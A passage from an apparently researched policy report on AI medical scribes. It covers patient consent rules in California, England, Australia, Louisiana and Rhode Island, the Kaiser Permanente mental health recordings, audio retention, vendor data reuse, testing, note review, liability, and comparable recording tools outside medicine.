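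The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk if the government buys carefully and clinicians review the notes. Clinician review is the weaker condition, because Ontario's guidelines told doctors to check drafts but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended requiring this confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to explore whether that was feasible. A confirmation button would at least remind doctors of their responsibility, though they could click it without reading the note.

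Supply Ontario also agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases, require evidence of bias testing and consider live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the combination of mandatory requirements and scored criteria was already appropriate. Minimum scores could still fix the worst problem, because a vendor could no longer make up for inaccurate notes with points for having offices in Ontario.

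Better purchasing would still leave some tools unchecked, because health care providers in Ontario may use scribes that Supply Ontario has not approved. The Auditor General describes an incident at one hospital in September 2024, before the approved list existed. An unapproved AI transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded patient information discussed at a meeting, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Asking the patients for consent at their appointments would not have protected them, because they were not at the meeting.

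### Recorded mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente

Mental health visits are among those where patients are least comfortable with a scribe. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) describes how Kaiser Permanente clinicians in California use Abridge in these visits. The clinicians must ask patients for consent, but several told the reporter that the consent process does not explain where Kaiser stores recordings, how long it keeps them or who can access them. They said this is partly because Kaiser has not told clinicians.

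Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland who chose not to use the scribe, said she and colleagues had asked managers about privacy protections. She summarized the usual answer as "We are compliant. That's it. That's all you need to know." Another social worker, Ligia Pacheco, said a supervisor had called it unprofessional for a colleague to raise personal beliefs about AI at work.

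Kaiser replied that "no one is recorded without their knowledge and consent" and that it keeps recordings for no longer than 14 days, The Markup reports. It also says it does not use the data to train AI models, according to HSJ Chronicle's *Medical Providers May Be Recording Mental Health Care Visits*. A clinician could tell a patient these useful facts in one sentence. But in Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*, a Kaiser spokesperson would say only that it keeps the material for "a limited period". If Kaiser tells some reporters more than others, it is plausible that some of its therapists do not know how long it keeps recordings.

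Marcucci-Morris also described pressure to use the scribe. As a union representative, she attends workplace investigations into late documentation, and she said managers often recommend Abridge there as a way to save time and avoid further discipline. She called this coercive. If her account is accurate, the pressure also affects patients, because a therapist who needs the scribe to keep up with the workload has a reason not to dwell on the patient's right to refuse.

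The reporting relies on a few clinicians, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. Marcucci-Morris sits on a union committee that bargains with Kaiser, but her complaint about missing information is credible because physicians in Toronto and at NYU Langone, who had no part in those negotiations, also did not know how their scribes handled data.

Not all the clinicians opposed the scribe. Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic, told Proof News that its draft notes were "pretty darn good" and that she liked having transcripts to review after a busy day. But she objected to Kaiser keeping recordings after she had finished with them, because this leaves more time for a breach. She wanted Kaiser to destroy each recording once she had completed her note.

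One patient feared that an employer or relatives might learn what they had told their therapist, according to LAist. A social worker in Los Angeles said many of her patients with HIV did not want the diagnosis in their charts. Therapists can protect such patients by writing brief notes that leave out intimate details. An AI scribe can also draft a brief note, but it has to record everything first, so the brief note does little for a patient who worries about the recording.

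## Rules for AI that listens to conversations

HIPAA does not specifically require US clinics to tell patients about an AI scribe, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026). Recording laws fill part of that gap, and some state legislatures and foreign regulators have begun to write rules for scribes. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that only a few US states require clinicians to disclose a scribe during visits. Nearly half of the 3,151 physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online network for doctors, described their institution's AI policies as "still evolving".

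### Asking before the visit and again in the room

Under the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), a clinic should mention the scribe early, for example when the patient books or registers. The clinician should then discuss the scribe at the start of the visit, including its risks and the alternatives, and give the patient enough time to decide. The guidance is looser about documenting consent. Clinics may rely on online booking terms or an opt-out privacy notice, and many patients will read neither.

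The UC Davis survey suggests that many patients want early notice, but no study described here has tested whether giving it changes how many patients agree or how much they understand.

Asking twice can also undo a refusal. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, describe a fictional patient who declines recording before a visit because they want to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. At the clinic, an assistant says that "most patients consent". The doctor, who explains that the tool is something they rely on, asks whether the patient has a specific worry. The patient gives in and never asks about the drugs. A clinic could avoid this by treating an early refusal as final and asking again only those patients who agreed to recording the first time.

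The main drawback is that this takes time during the visit. Gerke and Simon suggest a short video about the tool's benefits and privacy risks, with staff available to answer questions. A video would also give every patient the same facts, even if their clinician does not know where the data go.

Some rules are stricter for mental health care. Rhode Island requires written consent when clinicians use AI in recorded therapy sessions, according to *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), by the law firm Nixon Peabody. Maine requires mental health professionals to get consent before they use ambient listening, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. These rules cover the visits that patients say worry them most. In Australia, some doctors' insurers advise written consent for scribes in general, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes*, a page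 from the general practitioners' college (RACGP). A signature proves that the clinic asked for consent, but the patient may not have read the form.

### A spoken yes, noted in the chart

The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Healthcare Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) calls for explicit spoken consent from everyone in the room before recording each visit, and for the clinician to note the answer in the chart. Under the guide, neither a sign on the wall nor HIPAA compliance is enough. The center receives federal funding, but its guide is educational material, not an official state rule.

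Its sample script takes less than a minute to read aloud. The clinician explains that a "secure AI tool" will record the conversation and draft a note, that the clinician will finalize the note, and that the patient can decline without affecting that day's care. The script includes a promise that the recording "is not used for your care beyond documentation", but does not specify what the vendor may do with it. It also does not name the vendor, give a date for deleting the recording, or mention product improvement. These subjects made NYU Langone patients less willing to agree, so a patient could hear the whole script without learning the facts most likely to change their answer.

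A chart entry about consent is useful only if someone wrote it in response to the patient's answer. The patient suing Sharp HealthCare alleges that his chart recorded a consent he never gave. The California center's suggested wording, "patient verbally consented/declined", is safer than a ready-made sentence because the clinician has to choose one of the two. A clinic could also set up the software so that recording cannot start until the clinician has chosen. If clinicians also entered refusals, the clinic could calculate a refusal rate without relying on anyone's memory.

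### Is notice enough?

In England, clinicians can use an AI scribe without explicit consent. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* relies on implied consent, which means that a patient who seeks care also accepts the ordinary handling of information that the care requires, including the use of a scribe to keep the record. Because patients may not expect a scribe, the clinician has to tell them at the start of the session, and has to respect a refusal. NHS England adds that patients who already know the technology may eventually not need to be told every time.

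US law offers some support for the same view. Gerke and Simon argue that the legal doctrine of informed consent covers treatments and procedures, and that a scribe that only transcribes and summarizes is unlikely to count as either. But they think the ethical duty to explain the tool is broader than the legal one. There is also a practical argument, since patients asked the same question at every appointment may stop listening to it.

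The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026) originally required the patient's verbal consent. It would also have required clinicians to proceed without AI transcription if the patient declined, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*. The final version, *Act No. 649* (2026), took effect in August 2026 and requires only that the clinician disclose the recording aloud before it starts. It does not expressly give patients a right to opt out, and it does not cover relatives who come along.

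The first argument for consent is that AI scribes record the patient's own words and usually send them to a company, unlike the notes doctors have always taken without asking. In some Australian states, recording a private conversation without consent is a crime, so Avant, an insurer for doctors, advises asking every time. The second argument is that patients who are only given a notice have to interrupt if they want to object. Few patients refused at Kaiser Permanente, but agreement was much lower with NYU Langone's longer script, which suggests that many patients who stay silent would not agree if they were given a full explanation.

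Just being told that an AI scribe is in use would be an improvement for many patients. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. Only 16% said a health care provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% did not know. The question covered every kind of AI, so the survey does not measure how many patients had a scribe without knowing.

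In a routine visit, giving notice with a right to refuse may have much the same effect as asking for explicit consent. Clinicians in England and California who follow their guidance speak to the patient before recording and leave the scribe off if the patient says no. But if the patient hesitates or says nothing, the clinician in England is allowed to record and the one in California is not. Patients who find it hard to refuse a doctor are the most likely to stay silent, so explicit consent mainly protects them. Nobody appears to have compared refusal rates under the two approaches.

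Whether patients can refuse without consequences may matter more than whether the rule requires notice or consent. Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, tells patients that clinicians must get their informed consent and should offer another way of recording the visit if asked. But *Off the Record*, a report by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, cites news stories about clinics that turned away patients who declined, including a Melbourne psychiatrist who would not take them on. A patient who needs such a clinic may agree just to be seen. In England, clinicians must respect a refusal, but NHS England also tells them to explain how it might affect care, for example by leaving less time for the conversation. Even if that explanation is accurate, a nervous patient may hear it as a warning.

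| Place | What the clinician must do before recording | If the patient objects |
|---|---|---|
| California, as the consent guide describes it | Get an explicit yes from everyone present | The visit continues without the recording |
| Australia | Get informed consent | The clinician should offer another method |
| England | Tell the patient | The clinician must not use the scribe |
| Rhode Island | Notify the patient | The patient can opt out, according to the law's Senate sponsor |
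| Louisiana | Disclose the recording aloud | The act does not provide for an opt-out |

It is not entirely clear whether Rhode Island gives patients the right to refuse AI scribes. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026), Senator Pamela Lauria, a nurse practitioner, said the law ensures that patients can opt out. In *Testimony on 26-S 2570, An Act Relating to Health and Safety* (2026), about an earlier version, the ACLU of Rhode Island made the weaker claim that patients who know about the tool can ask to opt out.

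### A signal and a way to stop

A light or a tone could remind everyone that the scribe is running, and a pause button within the patient's reach would make it easier to stop. The patient suing Sharp argues that the clinic should have used a visible or audible signal. None of the official texts described here requires such a signal, but several cover stopping the scribe. The California center tells clinicians to stop immediately if the patient withdraws consent, and NHS England tells buyers to choose software that can stop processing when somebody objects.

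Australia and England differ on what happens to existing recordings when a patient withdraws consent partway through a visit. The Australian Commission tells clinicians to delete any data and outputs. In England, a patient's refusal under the common law applies only to future use, though the patient can separately object to continued storage. If a patient mentions heavy drinking and then asks the doctor to turn the scribe off, the Australian approach removes the remark from the software, but the doctor also loses the draft of everything discussed earlier and has to write the note from memory.

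The evidence for a recording signal is indirect. Most patients interviewed in the Dutch study had not noticed the microphone or software, and people cannot pause a recording they have forgotten. But a constant reminder might make some patients hold back more. A clinic could test this by randomly choosing which rooms have a recording light, then asking patients in confidence what they left out.

Clinicians can also decide to leave the scribe off. NHS England tells them to use their judgment in highly sensitive conversations. This protects patients who would not dare to object, but only if the clinician correctly guesses what the patient considers sensitive.

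### Limits on secondary use

NHS England tells health organizations to ensure that vendors use patient data only for the patient's own care. A vendor that decides for itself how to use the data may become jointly responsible for complying with data protection law. In Texas, a doctors' liability insurer advises physicians to make sure AI tools do not use patients' information to train other AI tools, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*.

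A US criminal case shows why permission to record should not cover every later use. In *US v. Hollern*, which Gerke and Simon describe, a chiropractor's patients had signed forms allowing recordings for medical purposes. The chiropractor used the recordings to teach other chiropractors to persuade patients to accept long courses of treatment, and was convicted under the federal wiretap law. Using recordings to improve a product is much less sinister, but patients who agreed to be recorded for a medical note may not have agreed to that use either.

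Removing names from a recording is not enough to de-identify it. Gerke and Simon explain that a hospital may have to alter the voice with software, or destroy the audio and keep only a de-identified transcript. Even then, someone can sometimes identify the patient using other data sets. According to the law firm Phelps Dunbar, a separate Texas law on biometric identifiers could apply if a tool uses voiceprints to identify individuals.

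Vendors have a reasonable argument for using recordings, since speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents and real conversations could help fix that. If only patients who opt in supply the data, the groups most wary of recording may be missing, and the software may keep working poorly for them. Still, a separate question would let patients have the note without contributing to the product, which many at NYU Langone seemed to want. Asking it would take time in a short visit, so clinics would do better to ask beforehand.

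Patients also need a way to find out what the clinic and vendor have agreed. Digital Rights Watch found that fewer than 7% of Australian medical providers using scribes mentioned them in their privacy policies. None of the Australian vendors it reviewed disclosed which AI models they used.

### Keep the audio or delete it?

NHS England allows organizations to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has approved the summary, unless they need them longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Early deletion protects patients' privacy and lets clinicians truthfully promise that the recording will be deleted soon.

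Doctors' organizations have another reason to prefer this. In *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, Henry describes the brief that the American Medical Association and two Washington State groups filed in *Raphael v. Mantei*, the case about a patient's request for her audio. They argued that a recording is temporary material that "does not contain a practitioner’s professional judgment". They also wanted courts to protect such material from discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. That would spare doctors from having every word of a visit examined in a lawsuit, but it could keep a patient from proving that a note is wrong.

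The main argument for keeping recordings is that nobody can check a note properly without them. Gerke and Simon warn that if a hospital destroys the audio before anyone has validated the transcript, physicians will have to rely on memory to find errors.

English patients can ask for a copy of the audio for as long as it exists, a right that the Washington judge denied to Raphael. The organization should pause deletion when they ask. Patients who dispute a note's accuracy can also ask the organization to restrict use of their data, which stops it from deleting the data in the meantime. But if the organization deletes the audio as soon as the doctor approves the note, the recording will usually be gone before patients have read the note and know they need it.

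Keeping the audio for a short, fixed period would largely address both concerns. The clinic could give the patient two or three weeks to read the signed note, then delete the audio unless someone disputes the note. Kaiser states a limit of 14 days, so at least one large health system considers such a period workable. Clinics would have to give patients quick access to the note and tell them about the deadline.

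Hospitals could separately ask some patients for permission to keep a recording for an audit. If reviewers compared 300 randomly chosen signed notes with the audio and found no serious errors, the hospital could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of signed notes had one. Patients who allow this may differ from those who do not, so the audit would not represent all patients equally well. The hospital would still have an estimate of how often its notes contain serious errors, which almost no hospital has now, without keeping every patient's recording.

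### Testing scribes before buying them

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells buyers to ask for evidence of a product's errors and omissions, with validation from clinicians like those who will use it. NHS England also runs a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions include everything it requires, and it endorses none of the suppliers. Ontario's auditors criticized a similar reliance on vendors' own statements.

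*Beyond Time Saved* proposes a more demanding test in three stages. Testers would first measure transcription errors by language, accent and dialect, then check whether the scribe assigned remarks to the right speaker, and finally look for missing clinical facts. Testing in this order would help show where an error began. If a scribe left out a patient's chest pain, the buyer could learn whether it transcribed the words wrongly or dropped them while summarizing. The paper also calls on vendors to publish results for each patient group as a routine condition of deployment.

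In Australia and the United Kingdom, many scribes can reach the market without approval as medical devices. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration does not regulate a scribe as a device if it only transcribes, organizes and summarizes what people said. It does regulate a scribe that suggests a diagnosis, and any scribe advertised as a way to guide treatment. The UK regulator took a similar position in July 2026, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). Under earlier NHS guidance, a product that used AI to write summaries was likely to count as a device.

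The distinction makes sense for software that recommends treatment, but an error in a summary, such as an invented allergy, can affect treatment too. Digital Rights Watch wants Australia to register scribes as devices and to publish a list of approved tools. Both steps together would catch some bad products, but they would also raise costs and could delay updates that fix known errors.

From January 2027, California will require developers of clinical decision support systems to document how they evaluated those systems, including for bias, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The definition covers AI that produces a recommendation or analysis to aid decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A scribe that only drafts notes may fall outside it, while one that also suggests orders would probably be covered.

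Test results also go out of date when the vendor changes the model. NHS England therefore tells hospital boards to make sure their contracts let them monitor performance and audit compliance throughout the term, including when the vendor updates the model. A hospital could rerun the same set of test conversations after each update, which would cost far less than a new purchasing exercise.

### Monitoring the review

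Rhode Island's law requires clinicians to notify the patient and to review AI-generated documentation for accuracy. To check whether clinicians review their notes, Bala (2026) suggests in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* that practices track how many notes go out unedited and treat a physician who stops editing as a warning sign. Bala, who works for a medical billing company, also wants practices to leave time for review instead of filling all the time saved with appointments.

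Counting unedited notes takes little work because the software already has the data. The count is more useful for choosing whose notes to audit than for judging doctors, because edit rates are a poor measure of errors and a doctor who knew about the target could meet it by changing a comma in every note. If one doctor signs 60% of drafts unchanged and colleagues sign 15%, reviewers could compare a few of that doctor's notes with the recordings to find out whether the drafts needed no edits.

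The timing of a review may matter as much as monitoring. The Australian Commission recommends that clinicians review the summary, ideally as soon as they finish with the patient, when they are most likely to notice something missing. But the next patient may be waiting. NHS England requires a check every time, soon enough for a "meaningful review". It adds that if the scribe has translated the conversation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the translation.

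Hospitals should monitor an AI scribe's effect on patients as well as the notes it writes. NHS England tells them to collect and analyze data independently of the manufacturer, and to watch for groups who hesitate to seek care because they oppose the scribe. Refusal rates would miss people who stay away, because they are never asked for consent.

Software could help with part of the review by comparing a draft note with the transcript and flagging any drug or diagnosis that nobody mentioned. Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers were much worse at noticing omissions, so a clinician who sees no flags could wrongly assume the note is complete. A hospital could use a checker for invented or altered facts, label it as checking only for those, and tell clinicians to look for missing facts themselves.

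### Who answers for an error

Most current guidance holds the clinician responsible. The Australian Commission states that responsibility stays with the clinician, and NHS England holds the person using the scribe accountable for what enters the record. If a supplier has too little insurance or does not accept responsibility, the cost of a claim may fall on the NHS organization, which cannot transfer its duty of care.

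Digital Rights Watch calls instead for vendors, practices and clinicians to share accountability. A clinician can correct one wrong dose but cannot change the software that keeps producing wrong doses, or control how the vendor stores recordings. The vendor can fix the software for thousands of users, and would have more reason to do so if it had to pay for some of the harm.

But only the people in the room know what happened there, and clinicians might check notes less carefully if they expected the vendor to pay for errors. Vendors would also pass the cost on through higher prices. No study described here measures how liability affects the accuracy of notes.

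One sensible division of responsibility would follow what each party can control. The vendor would answer for breaches of its systems, changes it made without telling buyers, and error patterns it knew about but did not disclose. The clinician would answer for mistakes that a reasonable review should have caught. This is close to how the NYU Langone patients assigned blame, though they held the physician mainly responsible for medical errors. Hospitals could write much of this division into contracts without waiting for new laws.

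In Louisiana, a licensing board may discipline clinicians who fail to disclose a recording, but they are immune from civil liability unless they acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 649 (HB 475)* (2026). Arnall Golden Gregory warns clinicians not to treat this as complete protection, because other privacy and recording laws still apply. The immunity probably still makes it harder for patients who were never told about a recording to get compensation.

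### Meetings, call centers and recording glasses

Similar software now listens to conversations outside medicine. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in a federal court in California in August 2025, a man without an Otter account alleged that the company's notetaker recorded a video meeting he attended. He also alleged that Otter used such recordings to train its software and left the account holder to get everyone's permission. Scribe vendors likewise tend to leave consent to the hospital, but a hospital has duties to its patients that a meeting host may not have to guests.

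In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's AI product for call centers transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the agents. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let the case continue because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. The judge decided only that the claims could go forward. A federal court in Illinois later dismissed claims about AI analysis of a dental company's calls, so US courts have not settled how far recording laws reach.

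Smart glasses can record people who have no relationship with any company involved. Louisiana's Act 965 requires people to notify everyone else in a direct conversation before recording or transcribing it with smart glasses, according to LAMMICO, an insurer for doctors. A patient who records an appointment this way therefore has to tell the doctor first, much as the doctor has to disclose a scribe. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, summarizes what appears to be the same measure and lists exceptions for people recording in their own home, vehicle or place of business. If the final act includes these exceptions, a shop owner could record a customer in the shop without telling them.

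How well the medical rules transfer to other settings depends on four conditions. Clinics usually meet all four at least in part, but those settings often do not.

| Setting | Professional duty to the person recorded | Someone who signs the output | Benefit to the person recorded | Real chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe in a clinic | Yes | Yes, though they may not read it closely | Often, through more attention or a fuller note | Usually, but refusing can feel awkward |
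| Meeting assistant | Usually none | Usually nobody | Sometimes, if everyone receives the notes | Weak when an employer runs the meeting |
| Call-center AI | Depends on the business | Usually nobody | Possibly a faster answer | Often only by hanging up |
| Recording glasses | Usually none | Nobody | Rarely | Only if they know and can leave |

Professional duty matters most in deciding whether to require consent or only notice. NHS England can rely on implied consent because the clinician must keep the conversation confidential and uses the note for the patient's own care. Neither reason applies to a stranger with smart glasses, and often neither applies to a sales call. Silence is therefore a weaker basis for recording outside medicine, even though the conversations are usually less private. Requiring explicit consent for every call about a phone bill may be excessive, but callers also discuss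 debts and illnesses, and the software cannot identify those calls before it starts recording.

Errors are also more likely to go uncorrected when nobody signs the output. A meeting summary might record that an employee promised to finish a project by Friday when they had said they would try. A doctor has a professional duty to check a note, but there may be nobody with a duty to check the summary. A reasonable substitute would be to send it to everyone in the meeting and give them a few days to correct it before anyone relies on it. Call centers could let customers see and challenge a summary that affects a claim or complaint.

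How much people should have to accept when they are recorded depends partly on how much they benefit. Many patients tolerate a scribe because it lets their doctor look at them more. A caller may get little from software that mainly helps the company train agents or sell products, so the case for letting the vendor reuse the call is even weaker than for a medical visit.

People find it hardest to refuse when the other side has power over them. Employees may not feel able to object to their manager's notetaker, and the same can be true of clinicians. Clinicians who sign CHCANYS's *Provider Consent to the Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026), a template from a New York association of community health centers, agree to recording at every patient visit. The form has a signature line but no option to decline.

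From January 2027, California's new customer service law will require large businesses to provide access to a human agent, with exceptions for certain hospital communications, Reed Smith reports. This will not necessarily help callers refuse a recording. The callers in the Google case were already talking to human agents when the software allegedly listened. To give them a real choice, a company would need to let them continue the call with the AI turned off, as a doctor can continue a visit without the scribe.
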